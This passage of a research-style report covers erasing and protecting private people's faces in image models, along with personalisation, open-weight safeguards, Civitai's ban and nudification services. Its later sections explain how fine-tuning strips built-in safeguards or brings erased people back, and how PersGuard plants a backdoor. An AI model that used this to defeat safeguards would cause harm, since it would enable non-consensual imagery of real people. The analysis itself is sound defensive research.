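After 50 erasures with GUIDE, the model was essentially unable to reproduce anyone's likeness. SUGAR did much less damage, though the damage still grew with each batch. After 50 erasures with SUGAR, erased people had a similarity of 0.24 to their original faces, not far below the 0.35 to 0.46 for people the model was supposed to keep.

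Nguyen and colleagues also asked 60 participants to match faces from before and after erasure, using 20 people who had been erased and 20 who had not. With both SUGAR and GUIDE, 80% to 100% of participants failed to match most of the erased faces. They correctly matched the faces that had not been erased 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. The researchers report removing up to 200 people, although their main results stop at 50.

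Turning every erased person into the same average face creates a privacy problem, because anyone who uploads a person's photograph and gets that face back can tell that the person asked to be erased. Giving each person a different substitute face makes the erasure harder to detect.

Diffusion models need different methods. *Black Hole-Driven Identity Absorbing in Diffusion Models* (Shaheryar, Lee and Jung, 2025) presents BIA, a method that works at the bottleneck of the denoising network, where the network's internal description of the picture is most compact. BIA surrounds the person's position there with nearby points that belong to other people, so that the erased identity disappears among them.

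### IREU's mask and shift

IREU, which Shi, Zhang and Yang published in June 2026, leaves the denoising network alone. It changes only the portrait generator's image encoder.

IREU first finds which parts of the embedding describe the person. Software swaps another face into the photograph, keeping the hair, pose and background as similar as possible. The original encoder converts both versions into embeddings, $z$ and $z_f$. Their difference, $\Delta z = z - z_f$, is largest in the entries that respond most to the change of face. IREU selects the top 40% of entries with a mask $M$, which is 1 for selected entries and 0 for the rest.

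It then calculates a shifted embedding,

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(M \odot \Delta z)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift moves the selected entries further from the swapped face and leaves the others unchanged. With $\alpha = 100$, it is 100 times the original difference, and larger values gave no further benefit.

Finally, training adjusts the encoder to output $\tilde z$ for the person's photograph while keeping its outputs the same for randomly chosen photographs of other people. When someone uploads a picture of the erased person, the generator receives the wrong description and draws a different face.

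Shi and colleagues compared IREU with BIA and with a simple baseline that shifts the whole embedding. The first three rows of the table give the similarity between the generated picture and the input photograph. The last row gives the results of a study in which 54 participants compared pictures of the target from before and after the erasure. Each cell gives the result for erasing one person, followed by the result for erasing five.

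| Test | BIA | Baseline | IREU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs used in the erasure | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Other photographs of the erased people | 0.18 / 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Photographs of other people | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Judged to be the same person | 27.9% / 59.0% | 8.3% / 11.8% | 7.0% / 12.5% |

The second row matters most in practice, because a former partner or classmate is unlikely to use the exact photograph the person gave the provider. IREU's 0.15 is far below the 0.55 the generator achieves for other people, so the erasure generalises to new photographs. But 0.15 is an average, and some photographs may work much better for the user than others. The participants were also comparing pairs of pictures, which is a different task from recognising a friend.

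The mask helps because erasing five people with the baseline reduced similarity for everyone else to 0.01, which would make the generator useless.

IREU's altered encoder also worked in a second portrait generator, PhotoMaker, without further training. A developer could therefore protect several products with one edit if they share an encoder. However, the main experiments used a generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext rely on the photograph's fine detail, not just a compact embedding of the face. None of these face-erasure methods has been shown to work on such an editor.

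These experiments again used celebrity photographs, but that is less of a problem here because a portrait generator can depict someone who wasn't in its training data. Researchers could therefore repeat the test with private volunteers and get a meaningful result.

"Forgetting" is a misleading word because the original encoder may hold no information about a private individual, whereas after IREU it has learned to respond to their face in a special way. The edited encoder works much like a face recognition gate with its gallery built into the parameters, and it makes similar errors. An erased region that is too narrow misses some of the person's photographs, and one that is too wide affects people who look like them.

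### Why erased people can return

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent their method of erasing concepts, even with access to the model's weights. Later research contradicts this. Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods and found that most performed poorly, particularly at preserving other content and preventing the erased concept from returning.

Erasure usually suppresses a concept without removing what the model learned about it. ESD and UCE change how the model responds to particular words. The parameters that draw a person's eyes, jaw and hair also draw everyone else's, so these methods have to leave most of those parameters intact. The face can reappear if another input produces the same internal state that the person's name used to produce. Further training can also teach the model to depict the person again, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026)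 criticises how little existing methods address whether an erasure lasts through such training.

True removal would give the same model as retraining without the person's data. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, show that methods that need less computation can fall short of this even when the outputs look right. Traces of the erased data remained inside the models they examined. In image classifiers, they could use these traces to determine with up to 90% accuracy whether a particular category had been erased. The risk for a person is again that someone could discover their removal request, even without recovering their face.

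One defence is to train the model against recovery attempts while erasing the concept. AdvUnlearn does this in the text encoder. *TEA* also changes the text encoder and reports similar resistance for ten erased celebrities, with less damage to the model's depictions of other people. Xiao and colleagues instead push the model's internal features for the erased data away from their original values, then retrain on the remaining data. Afterwards, their own test did little better than random guessing, and the method used 2% to 12% of the resources needed for full retraining.

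Even that could be expensive for a large image model. If training cost $10 million (an invented figure), each round of erasure would cost between $200,000 and $1.2 million, although one round could cover many people.

Even if a private individual were completely removed from a model, a user could still generate images of them by supplying a reference image, which works even if the person was never in the training data.

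### Requests from many people

The largest of these experiments erased 100 names with MACE and 200 faces with SUGAR. IREU's main tests erased at most five people, and PIU erased only one at a time. An opt-out list of a million people would be thousands of times larger than the largest of these tests.

The training required may also grow faster than the number of people to be erased. IREU needed 1,000 training steps for one person and 12,000 for five, or 2,400 per person. Two data points don't establish a trend, but they are no reason to expect larger batches to need fewer steps per person. New requests would keep arriving, and every new version of the model would need the same erasures again.

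ESD can work from a name alone, but a method that blocks a face needs images of it. IREU requires one photograph of each person. PIU used about ten on average, with deliberately varied poses and lighting. People who want AI companies to have fewer images of their face would therefore have to send photographs to each company.

The provider could delete the photograph after editing the model, but then it would have to ask for another when it released a new model. If it kept the photographs or embeddings, it would have the same biometric database that a recognition gate requires. It would also have to verify each person's identity, because otherwise anyone could have an ex-partner or business rival erased and stop them from editing their own portraits.

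### Does data protection law require it?

Researchers often justify this work by citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Shi and colleagues write that it requires model owners to honor users' requests for erasure, and Lee and colleagues call it a "regulatory imperative" to unlearn faces that no prompt can specify. The law does not clearly require as much as either statement claims.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data. The right applies on certain grounds, such as when the person withdraws the consent the processing relied on, or when the processing was unlawful. It has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. The article doesn't mention AI models or prescribe a technical method for erasing data.

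A developer that still has someone's photographs in its training set may have to delete them. It is harder to determine whether the trained parameters also contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must assess each case. The case for finding personal data in the parameters would be much stronger if the model reproduced someone's photograph than if it drew a stranger when given that person's name.

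The argument for erasing a person from a model is weakest when a user supplies a reference image. If the developer never had a private individual's photographs, the model may contain nothing about them to erase. Its ability to draw an uploaded face isn't stored information about that person. The provider processes personal data when it receives the upload, and may have to delete the file and the resulting picture, but that wouldn't prevent someone from uploading another photograph.

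A duty to block someone's face in future would be closer to a right not to be depicted, which legislators could create, than to a right to erasure.

### The remaining risk

Erasing a private individual's name from a model gives them almost no protection, because the name rarely produces their face. Erasing their face addresses a more realistic threat, but only for people who have asked for it and only in the models edited at their request. Someone with a photograph could still use an unedited model, face-swapping software, or inpainting that leaves the original face in place.

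## What does training a model on a few photographs of someone change?

Personalisation, the opposite of erasure, means adapting an image model to depict a specific person, either by training it further on their photographs or by adding a network that takes a photograph the user supplies as input. People use it to make avatars and try on clothes virtually, but it works just as well on photographs of a stranger.

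### Three ways to teach a model a face

Textual inversion changes the least. It leaves all the model's parameters alone and searches for a new word vector $v$ that helps the model predict the noise in the person's photographs:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y(v))\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a photograph mixed with noise $\varepsilon$, and $y(v)$ is the text embedding of a caption that contains the new word. The search produces a single vector, $v$. Ordinary descriptions can't specify a stranger's face, but $v$ doesn't have to match any English phrase.

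DreamBooth retrains the model itself, usually on three to five pictures of the subject, according to *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026). The captions combine a rare placeholder word with a general class such as "person". Training on one face alone would teach the model to draw that face whenever it drew anybody, so DreamBooth adds a second term to the loss:

$$\|\varepsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\varepsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'},t',c')\|^2$$

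The first term trains the model to associate the placeholder caption $c$ with the person. The second trains it on pictures of generic people that the original model generated, with a caption $c'$ that omits the placeholder. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The user ends up with a complete altered copy of the model.

LoRA makes fine-tuning cheaper by restricting what training can change. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

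$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, it contains about 9.4 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 3,072 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 3,072 columns. Training therefore adjusts 2 × 3,072 × 16 = 98,304 numbers, about 1% as many as $W$ contains. The product $BA$ can still alter every entry of $W$, but each row of the change must be a combination of the 16 rows of $A$. Users share $B$ and $A$ as a small file that works with any copy of the same base model.

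DreamBooth and LoRA are often used together, since DreamBooth determines what the model is trained on and LoRA determines which of its numbers can change. *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared the options, mainly on pets and objects. It measured similarity with DINO, a general image-recognition network that isn't specialised in faces. The pictures scored 0.83 with DreamBooth, 0.82 with DreamBooth and LoRA, and 0.79 with textual inversion. By this measure, the methods that train fewer numbers do only slightly worse.

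### One photograph and no training

In encoder-based methods, a developer trains an image encoder once, on many people, and the encoder can then process a new face in a single pass.

*Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. A pretrained network extracts features from the photograph, and an adapter condenses them into a fixed number of "identity tokens". The image generator reads these tokens through extra attention layers. In the paper's examples, one token concentrates on the eyes, another on the nose and a third on the lips, and these roles stay the same from person to person.

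They also mixed the tokens of two people, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$:

$$Z = (1-\beta)\,Z_A + \beta\,Z_B$$

As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 1, the generated face changed gradually from the first person to the second. The encoder has evidently learned a general way to represent faces, which is why it works on people outside its training data.

Unified editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext don't need a separate identity encoder. Neither these editors nor systems that use such an encoder produce a model of the person that anyone could find and delete.

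### Why a model's ignorance doesn't last

Fine-tuning a model with DreamBooth takes about five photographs of someone, whereas early versions of Stable Diffusion needed hundreds before they could imitate a person from a name. Fine-tuning needs fewer mainly because it trains the model repeatedly on the same few photographs. In the original training, if 300 of 2 billion images show a particular woman, she appears in only one image out of 6.7 million. The model can also already generate faces from different angles and in different light, so it only has to learn what distinguishes hers.

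Personalisation therefore undoes any safeguard that depends on the model not knowing the person. A list of blocked names cannot catch a prompt that uses a placeholder word instead of the person's name. Fine-tuning can also make a model able to depict someone again after its developer has erased them. *IMMA* (2023), an early attempt at a defence, included restoring erased concepts among its tests.

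Filters that check what a picture shows work the same way whether the model learned the face last year or five minutes ago, as long as the provider controls the system.

### Counting the models

By December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 35,000 models of real people, all on one popular sharing site. They relied on the site's "Celebrity" tag after checking that it almost always indicated photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. Four in five of the models were LoRAs. One of the 2,804 uploaders had shared 975 models, while almost half had shared only one.

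The researchers gathered 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX from two sites and labelled each one by hand from its name and description. Models of real people, nearly all of them women, made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the FLUX variants. In December 2024, such models made up 44% of the FLUX LoRAs in the sample from the first site.

More than 1,000 of the models tagged "Celebrity" also had an Instagram tag. The finding that some subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers is based on one example, so it shows that models of people with so few followers exist, but not how common they are.

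The study's estimate that a model takes as few as 20 images and 15 minutes to make is also imprecise. Hawkins and colleagues didn't train any models themselves. They took the number of images from model descriptions and a user's guide, and the time from an online tutorial. Some of the most popular models used about 200 images. But DreamBooth uses only three to five, which suggests that 20 isn't a minimum, and many people have far more than 20 photographs on social media.

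Metadata can't show what users did with the models, since someone who downloads a file might generate thousands of pictures or none. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, so they couldn't test how closely the outputs resembled the people. None of the model descriptions they examined mentioned consent, which makes consent unlikely in most cases but doesn't rule it out.

The biggest gap in these counts concerns private individuals. The first count relied on the "Celebrity" tag, and the closer examination left out models with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on one site or 10 monthly downloads on the other. A model that a pupil trained on photographs of a classmate and shared with six friends would be missing from both counts, even if the pupil had uploaded it publicly.

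### What newer counts add

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sharing sites for models advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. Their data run to May 2026 and include 23,947 models, 935 of which offered likenesses of real people.

This doesn't mean that the number of such models has fallen from almost 35,000 to 935. The new study searched for a limited set of keywords and kept only models whose descriptions clearly advertised a harmful use. A model labelled only with a woman's name could easily be missing. The first site also banned models of real people in May 2025, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which gives uploaders a reason to describe them less openly.

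*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which examines pictures and videos instead of models, tells us more about private individuals. It covers 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, on an anonymous message board where users ask each other for sexual images of real people. Automated detectors identified 24,105 AI-generated items.

Of these, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities. The researchers counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so the non-celebrities roughly match what this report means by private individuals. Their classifier agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images, so the exact share is fairly uncertain, but the group would still not be small.

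Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier studies and call it a significant shift. Part of the difference must come from the choice of sites, because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how fast the problem has grown, but the 55.8% is still good evidence that private individuals are common targets wherever a community permits them.

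### Models that resist learning a face

A developer could try to release a model that is hard to personalise. *IMMA* introduced the idea of "immunising" a model by finding parameters from which fine-tuning on an unwanted concept makes little progress. (The alternative is to perturb the photographs before posting them, which a method in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) does in about a second per picture.)

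*Perturb a Model, Not an Image* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for specific people called APDM. The paper reports that the obvious approach, making the model worse at predicting noise in the person's photographs, also made its pictures of everything else worse.

APDM instead pairs each photograph with a generated picture of a generic person. For either picture, let $r$ be the change in the model's error compared with the original model $\phi$:

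$$r = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\|^2$$

Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,(r^+ - r^-)\big)$$

where $r^+$ is for the generic picture, $r^-$ is for the protected person, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls when the model gets worse at the person relative to the generic picture. A further term helps preserve the model's general abilities.

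The other half of the method simulates the fine-tuning and trains the model to resist it. APDM copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the person's photographs for 20 steps, and records at each step how the parameters should change to resist the fine-tuning. It adds these changes together, applies them to the real model, and repeats the process 800 times. The similarity score between the generated pictures and the person fell from 0.70 to 0.14 with this simulation, but only to 0.45 without it.

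The table shows how well the protection worked for people under different conditions, again using DINO similarity.

| Condition | Ordinary model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Photographs not used for the protection | 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| A different fine-tuning method | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| A different version of Stable Diffusion | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| A different placeholder word | 0.68 | 0.40 |

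The second row is encouraging, because someone who wants to depict a former partner will probably have pictures that the developer never saw. The last row is more worrying, because the protection partly depends on which word a stranger chooses, and the developer can't know that word in advance.

In a small study, APDM also did better than three methods that perturb photographs. The 25 participants chose its pictures as the hardest to recognise 86% of the time, but this doesn't show how often a friend would still recognise the person. A measure of image quality also worsened sharply, so many of the pictures may be unrecognisable because they are broken.

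Lee and colleagues tested whether the protected model could still learn other subjects by training it on a cat, a sneaker and a pair of glasses. It learned them about as well as the ordinary model did. But they did not test it on other people's faces, so a model that could no longer learn any human face would also have passed. A developer would need to know whether other customers could still make portraits of themselves.

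Protecting one person took about nine hours on one graphics card. At that rate, protecting a million people would take more than 1,000 years on the same card. This estimate also assumes that the protections could be combined in one model, and the researchers leave protecting more than one person to future work.

### Superman as a safeguard

PersGuard gives an image model a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input triggers. If someone fine-tunes the model on a protected person's photographs, the model might add a warning symbol to its pictures, leave the person out or draw Superman instead. Fine-tuning on anyone else's photographs is supposed to remove the backdoor, so other users get normal results.

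Fine-tuning would normally remove the backdoor for the protected person too. To prevent this, the developer trains the model on that person's photographs in advance, while adding the backdoor. Because the model has already learned the person's face, later fine-tuning changes it only slightly and the backdoor survives.

In a test with five people protected at once, similarity to the real person fell from between 0.75 and 0.91 to between 0.51 and 0.55. This is a stronger result than it sounds, because the pictures scored at least 0.95 for similarity to the intended Superman images. A score of about 0.5 is evidently what a picture of somebody else gets in this test, so these scores can't be compared directly with APDM's.

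The protection was much weaker when the user's wording or photographs differed from those the developer had prepared for. In the main comparison, the basic version reduced similarity to 0.24 when the developer had correctly guessed the wording the user would train with. With different wording, the score was 0.78. With photographs the developer had never seen, it was 0.88, so the protection had practically failed. A version trained on more varied wording did better in these two tests, at 0.53 and 0.56. Textual inversion also weakened the protection, because it doesn't change the parameters that contain the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested only a short period of fine-tuning, so the results don't establish how long the backdoor would last.

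*GIFT* (2025) immunises a model against learning whole kinds of content. Its tests cover objects, art styles and sexual material, and it made harmful content significantly harder to relearn. This could be more useful to private individuals than protecting them one at a time, since a model that can't learn to produce sexual images protects people who have never contacted the developer. But people could still use the model to humiliate someone in other ways.

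All these defences work only if the user starts from a protected model. APDM and PersGuard also don't block generation from a reference image. Shi and colleagues criticise APDM for this, since it targets fine-tuning and doesn't apply to the encoder-based generators they consider mainstream.

### What a hosted training service can check

Companies that fine-tune models for customers receive all the photographs before training starts, so they have more information than an image editor does. They can use face embeddings to detect that 20 pictures contain the same person, which helps them distinguish a request for a model of that person from a request for a watercolour style. They can then refuse the job or ask for evidence of consent.

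The best evidence would come from a liveness check like those some video services have used. The person records themselves, and the service compares every face in the training set with the recording. Honest users would run into problems if the service insisted that every picture match. If the software missed 1% of genuine matches, independently for each picture, about 18% of honest sets of 20 would contain at least one failure:

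$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

The service could instead discard the pictures that fail. An honest user would lose a picture or two, while someone who uploaded photographs of a stranger would have almost nothing left to train on.

This would be a strong safeguard, but none of the studies above tested whether hosted training services use it, or how often their existing checks fail. Any such check would have to be automatic, because human reviewers could not look through all the training photographs. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a vendor's case study in which one platform trained 868,069 LoRAs a month, or about 20 a minute, though most of these presumably had nothing to do with real people.

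The service also has to decide whether customers can download the LoRA. If it keeps the file on its own servers, it can filter every picture made with it and delete it if the person withdraws consent. Once a customer has a copy, the service can't filter the pictures made with that copy or delete it.

Screening the training photographs doesn't help if the training took place elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found two API providers offering access to 3,930 of the models in the study's collection. They also found a group of developers who had completed 914 commissions for custom models. A customer who can hire someone to train a model doesn't need a hosted training service or any technical skill. Most of the models in the collection didn't depict real people.

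### From shared files to single photographs

People on the message board that Cui and colleagues studied also shared fine-tuned models, which overwhelmingly depicted female celebrities. But most of the sexual images and videos depicted people who weren't famous, and requests for such people outnumbered requests for celebrities by almost three to one. The likely reason is that a model of a film star is useful to thousands of strangers, so it makes sense to train it once and share it. Only a few people want pictures of a particular neighbour, and it's easier for them to start from a photograph.

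The videos fit this explanation. They typically start from a single ordinary picture, and 60.3% of them depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 53.5% of the still images. The study doesn't establish how users made each item, so some of the private individuals may have been depicted using models that nobody shared. Still, the shared models seem to be a poor guide to who is at risk.

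Better screening of training photographs and public models would therefore mostly help people who are at least somewhat famous. A private individual is more at risk from someone who has one clear picture of them and an image editor that accepts it. Editing the picture requires no training, so there is no training set to screen or model file to remove, and defences against fine-tuning do not apply.

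## Which safeguards survive when anyone can download the model?

When someone runs an image editor on their own computer, the photograph, the request and the finished picture never reach the developer. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build in safeguards before release, and these work only as long as users can't easily remove them.

### Separate filters and built-in safeguards

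Request filters, output checks and watermarking are usually programs separate from the image model, which makes the same picture without them. A hosted service runs them for all its users, but someone who downloads the model can choose which to run.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1 in August 2022 with a classifier to block sexual images. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the classifier was no real barrier because users could switch it off, and the company had no practical way to enforce its usage terms.

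Separate filters still help businesses that want to follow the rules. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card for a large open-weight image editor, describes filters that come with the download. The licence requires users to run filters or review content manually, and the company may check known deployers at random. These measures could influence a firm with customers and a reputation to protect, but not someone who uses the model privately at home.

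A safeguard trained into the weights can't simply be switched off, because the same weights generate the image. Removing it requires further training, which takes images, a suitable graphics card and some skill. This usually costs far less than training the original model, since the network can already generate images of people.

Only one person has to remove a safeguard, because others can download the altered copy. If removal costs $C$ and $N$ people download the copy, the average cost is $C/N$ per person. In a hypothetical case where removal costs $1,000 and 10,000 people download the copy, the average is ten cents.

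Fine-tuning can also remove a built-in safeguard by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that fine-tuning the models on seemingly unrelated images could bring those concepts back.

### Leaving sexual images out of the training data

A developer can remove sexual pictures from the training data so that the network doesn't learn to draw naked bodies. Someone who wants to use the model for nudification then has to train it to draw them first. The network still learns faces, clothes and rooms, so filtering doesn't stop it from putting a clothed private individual in a false scene.

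Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, is the best-known case. Stability AI had filtered adult content out of the training data, and users complained that the model was poor at sexual images and celebrities. The technical report for the next major version, Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, gave no details about sexual content in the training data, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* infers from how people used the model that the company had included it again.

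The study compared the three generations on Civitai, a large site for sharing models and pictures. It used three explicit search terms to find images and counted the model variants that the site labelled as sexual.

| Version | Images found | Sexual variants | Sexual share of all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 128 | 186 | 17% |
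| Stable Diffusion XL | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 41% |

The first two columns of numbers, which make filtering look almost completely effective, exaggerate its effect because hardly anyone built on Stable Diffusion 2 for any purpose. The paper's ratios imply that it had only about 930 non-sexual variants, compared with about 76,000 for version 1. The share of variants that were sexual, which accounts for this difference, fell by about half. The researchers call the result an association and note that changes in the model's design or users' preferences may have contributed.

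People who disliked the filtered model, Stable Diffusion 2, could keep using the older one. Filtering therefore probably reduced the total amount of abuse much less than it reduced the new model's usefulness for abuse.

Filtering can also be too weak to prevent abuse. One developer of an open video model reported in a single sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content, yet its model became one of the most popular for sexual videos. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined what the developers of ten popular open video models had disclosed. Five of the ten licences prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery, but none of the developers reported any training after the main training run to suppress it, or mentioned testing whether fine-tuning could make the model produce it.

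### What Black Forest Labs tested

Black Forest Labs reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) that it filtered nude and pornographic material from the training data of its FLUX.2 models, then fine-tuned the models repeatedly to suppress unwanted output. An image model can refuse a request by ignoring part of it, cropping the picture or covering the person up.

An outside firm, Cinder, tested five FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts. In some tests, Cinder supplied a photograph of a clothed person and requested an undressed version. Human labellers judged the results partly by whether the person was still identifiable, which is close to this report's definition of a depiction.

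The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many "vulnerabilities" as other popular open-weight models. The fine-tuning reduced the number by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. This is good evidence that a developer can make an open model much less likely to undress someone in a photograph, at least as long as nobody alters the model.

Black Forest Labs published only relative rates, so the results don't show how often requests succeed. If an early version had complied with 20% of the requests (a hypothetical figure), the final version would still comply with between 0.4% and 4.6%. The company says ordinary moderation can remove nearly all the remaining failures, but people who run the model on a home computer can choose not to use it.

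The evaluation also couldn't measure how well the safeguards resist fine-tuning or add-on files, which is the most important question about a built-in safeguard. The company expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that an abuser needs, which is plausible but wasn't tested here.

The reported tests covered only sexual content and child abuse material. The model card advertises that users can supply a reference image of a character and generate new pictures without any training. Neither document suggests that the company tried to stop people from doing this with a photograph of a neighbour.

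### Training a model to resist tampering

During training, a developer can simulate attempts to remove a safeguard and adjust the model to withstand them. APDM used this idea to stop a model from learning one person's face. *GIFT* applies it to whole categories of content, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that GIFT withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual material while the model could still learn harmless images. A safeguard that withstands more steps takes more computation to remove, but it can still be removed.

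*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, October 2026) tests how long such resistance lasts. It starts with a model whose autoencoder is disrupted by cloaked photographs, which carry a faint protective perturbation. The autoencoder turns them into a high-contrast pattern instead of a faithful copy, which spoils the edit. An attacker can try to retrain the autoencoder to process cloaked photographs normally again.

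To resist this, the researchers trained the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{after}}(\psi)$$

where $\psi$ stands for the parameters after a simulated attack. The first term preserves the model's current behaviour, the second rewards protection that survives the attack, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The length of the simulation mattered because a short one, with only three to five updates, resembles just the beginning of a real attack. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a longer attack once per round of training, recorded how far it had moved the parameters, and started the short simulation from there.

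The protection score in the table measures how different an edit of a cloaked picture looks from the same edit of the original. An ordinary model scores 0.225, so a score at or below that means the attacker has removed the added protection. The last column measures how closely the model reproduces ordinary pictures (higher is better).

| Training | Score before attack | Score after 20 rounds of attack | Fidelity |
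|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The first two versions lost their protection within one round. The third kept most of its protection through all 20, but it made ordinary pictures worse for everyone who uses the model. Decibels are logarithmic, so a drop of 5.2 decibels means that the average squared error in those pictures was about 3.3 times as large.

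These results are for paintings, not faces. A second run of the best version ended at 0.495 instead of 0.622, and nobody designed an attack specifically to defeat the defence. The researchers assume that the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the parts they changed, which rules out protecting a model that is already public. They describe their result as a delay on a single consumer graphics card, "not security".

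The built-in safeguards tested so far can make an unaltered model much safer and slow down attempts to alter it, but no published test shows one that a determined person couldn't eventually remove with further training.

### Civitai's ban

People who can't alter a model themselves can look for a copy that somebody else has altered, so the sites that host these files have a lot of influence. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted tens of thousands of models of real people on one such site, Civitai. Its rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but, as the researchers point out, didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them. An uploader could therefore comply by choosing modest sample images.

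Even in 2023, the site had at least one request for a model of a private individual with no significant public presence online. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports the request and describes the feature behind it, which let users offer rewards for custom models.

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The same month, it had to stop taking credit card payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The threat to its income seems to have prompted the ban after years of criticism had failed to.

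Users started copying the files before the ban took effect. They later uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a general platform for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, a stricter rule than Civitai's old one. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites reporting that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

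Other copies went to a site that archives deleted models. Cui and colleagues examined 1,451 sexual models that users had shared on an anonymous message board, almost all of them through this archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. People on the board had little reason to share links that no longer worked, so this sample doesn't show what share of all deleted models survive.

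The ban still made these models harder to find. Almost 35,000 had been on one popular, searchable site, and the upload to Hugging Face contained about a seventh as many. Nobody has measured how many fewer people used them afterwards.

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied another section of the same message board and found that discussion of models and related files rose briefly in July and August 2025. They suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed users there. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with discussion before it, and the rise could have had another cause.

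### Why moderators miss private people

Sharing sites still moderate files largely by the descriptions, tags, trigger words and sample images that uploaders provide, according to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026). An uploader who wants to avoid detection can leave out the person's name. The paper cites a study of 221,304 files on Civitai in which 15.3% were flagged as targeting real people.

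The paper proposes examining the LoRA to find out what it was trained to draw. This could work well for a film star, because a moderator or a classifier might recognise the recurring face. Neither would recognise a private individual. The site would know only that the file produces one realistic woman, who might be the uploader, a consenting model, an invented character or a classmate.

A site could require proof of consent for any model file that consistently produces one realistic face. That would be a reasonable rule, though it would inconvenience some people who make invented characters. It wouldn't affect files that people send each other privately.

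Keyword searches are also a poor way to measure what remains. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 by searching for terms associated with abuse, but one of the terms was "realistic", so many of the results may be harmless.

### The market for nudification services

Many people who want to undress someone in a photograph pay a website to do it rather than download a model themselves. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, put the number of dedicated services at more than 200. These services build on open models and produce a picture from any uploaded photograph within minutes. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents per image.

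Once the operator of this business has removed or ignored the model's safeguards, every customer can use the model without them. But unlike a person with a private copy, the operator needs hosting, a way to take payments and a steady supply of new customers.

Mainstream companies have provided much of the infrastructure that nudification services use. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an audit of 85 nudification websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google's sign-in worked on 53. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found over 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores.

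Withdrawing these services can have a large effect. A deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users closed in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off and that it had lost data. Apple and Google can also remove an app from their stores, though its operator may still have a website.

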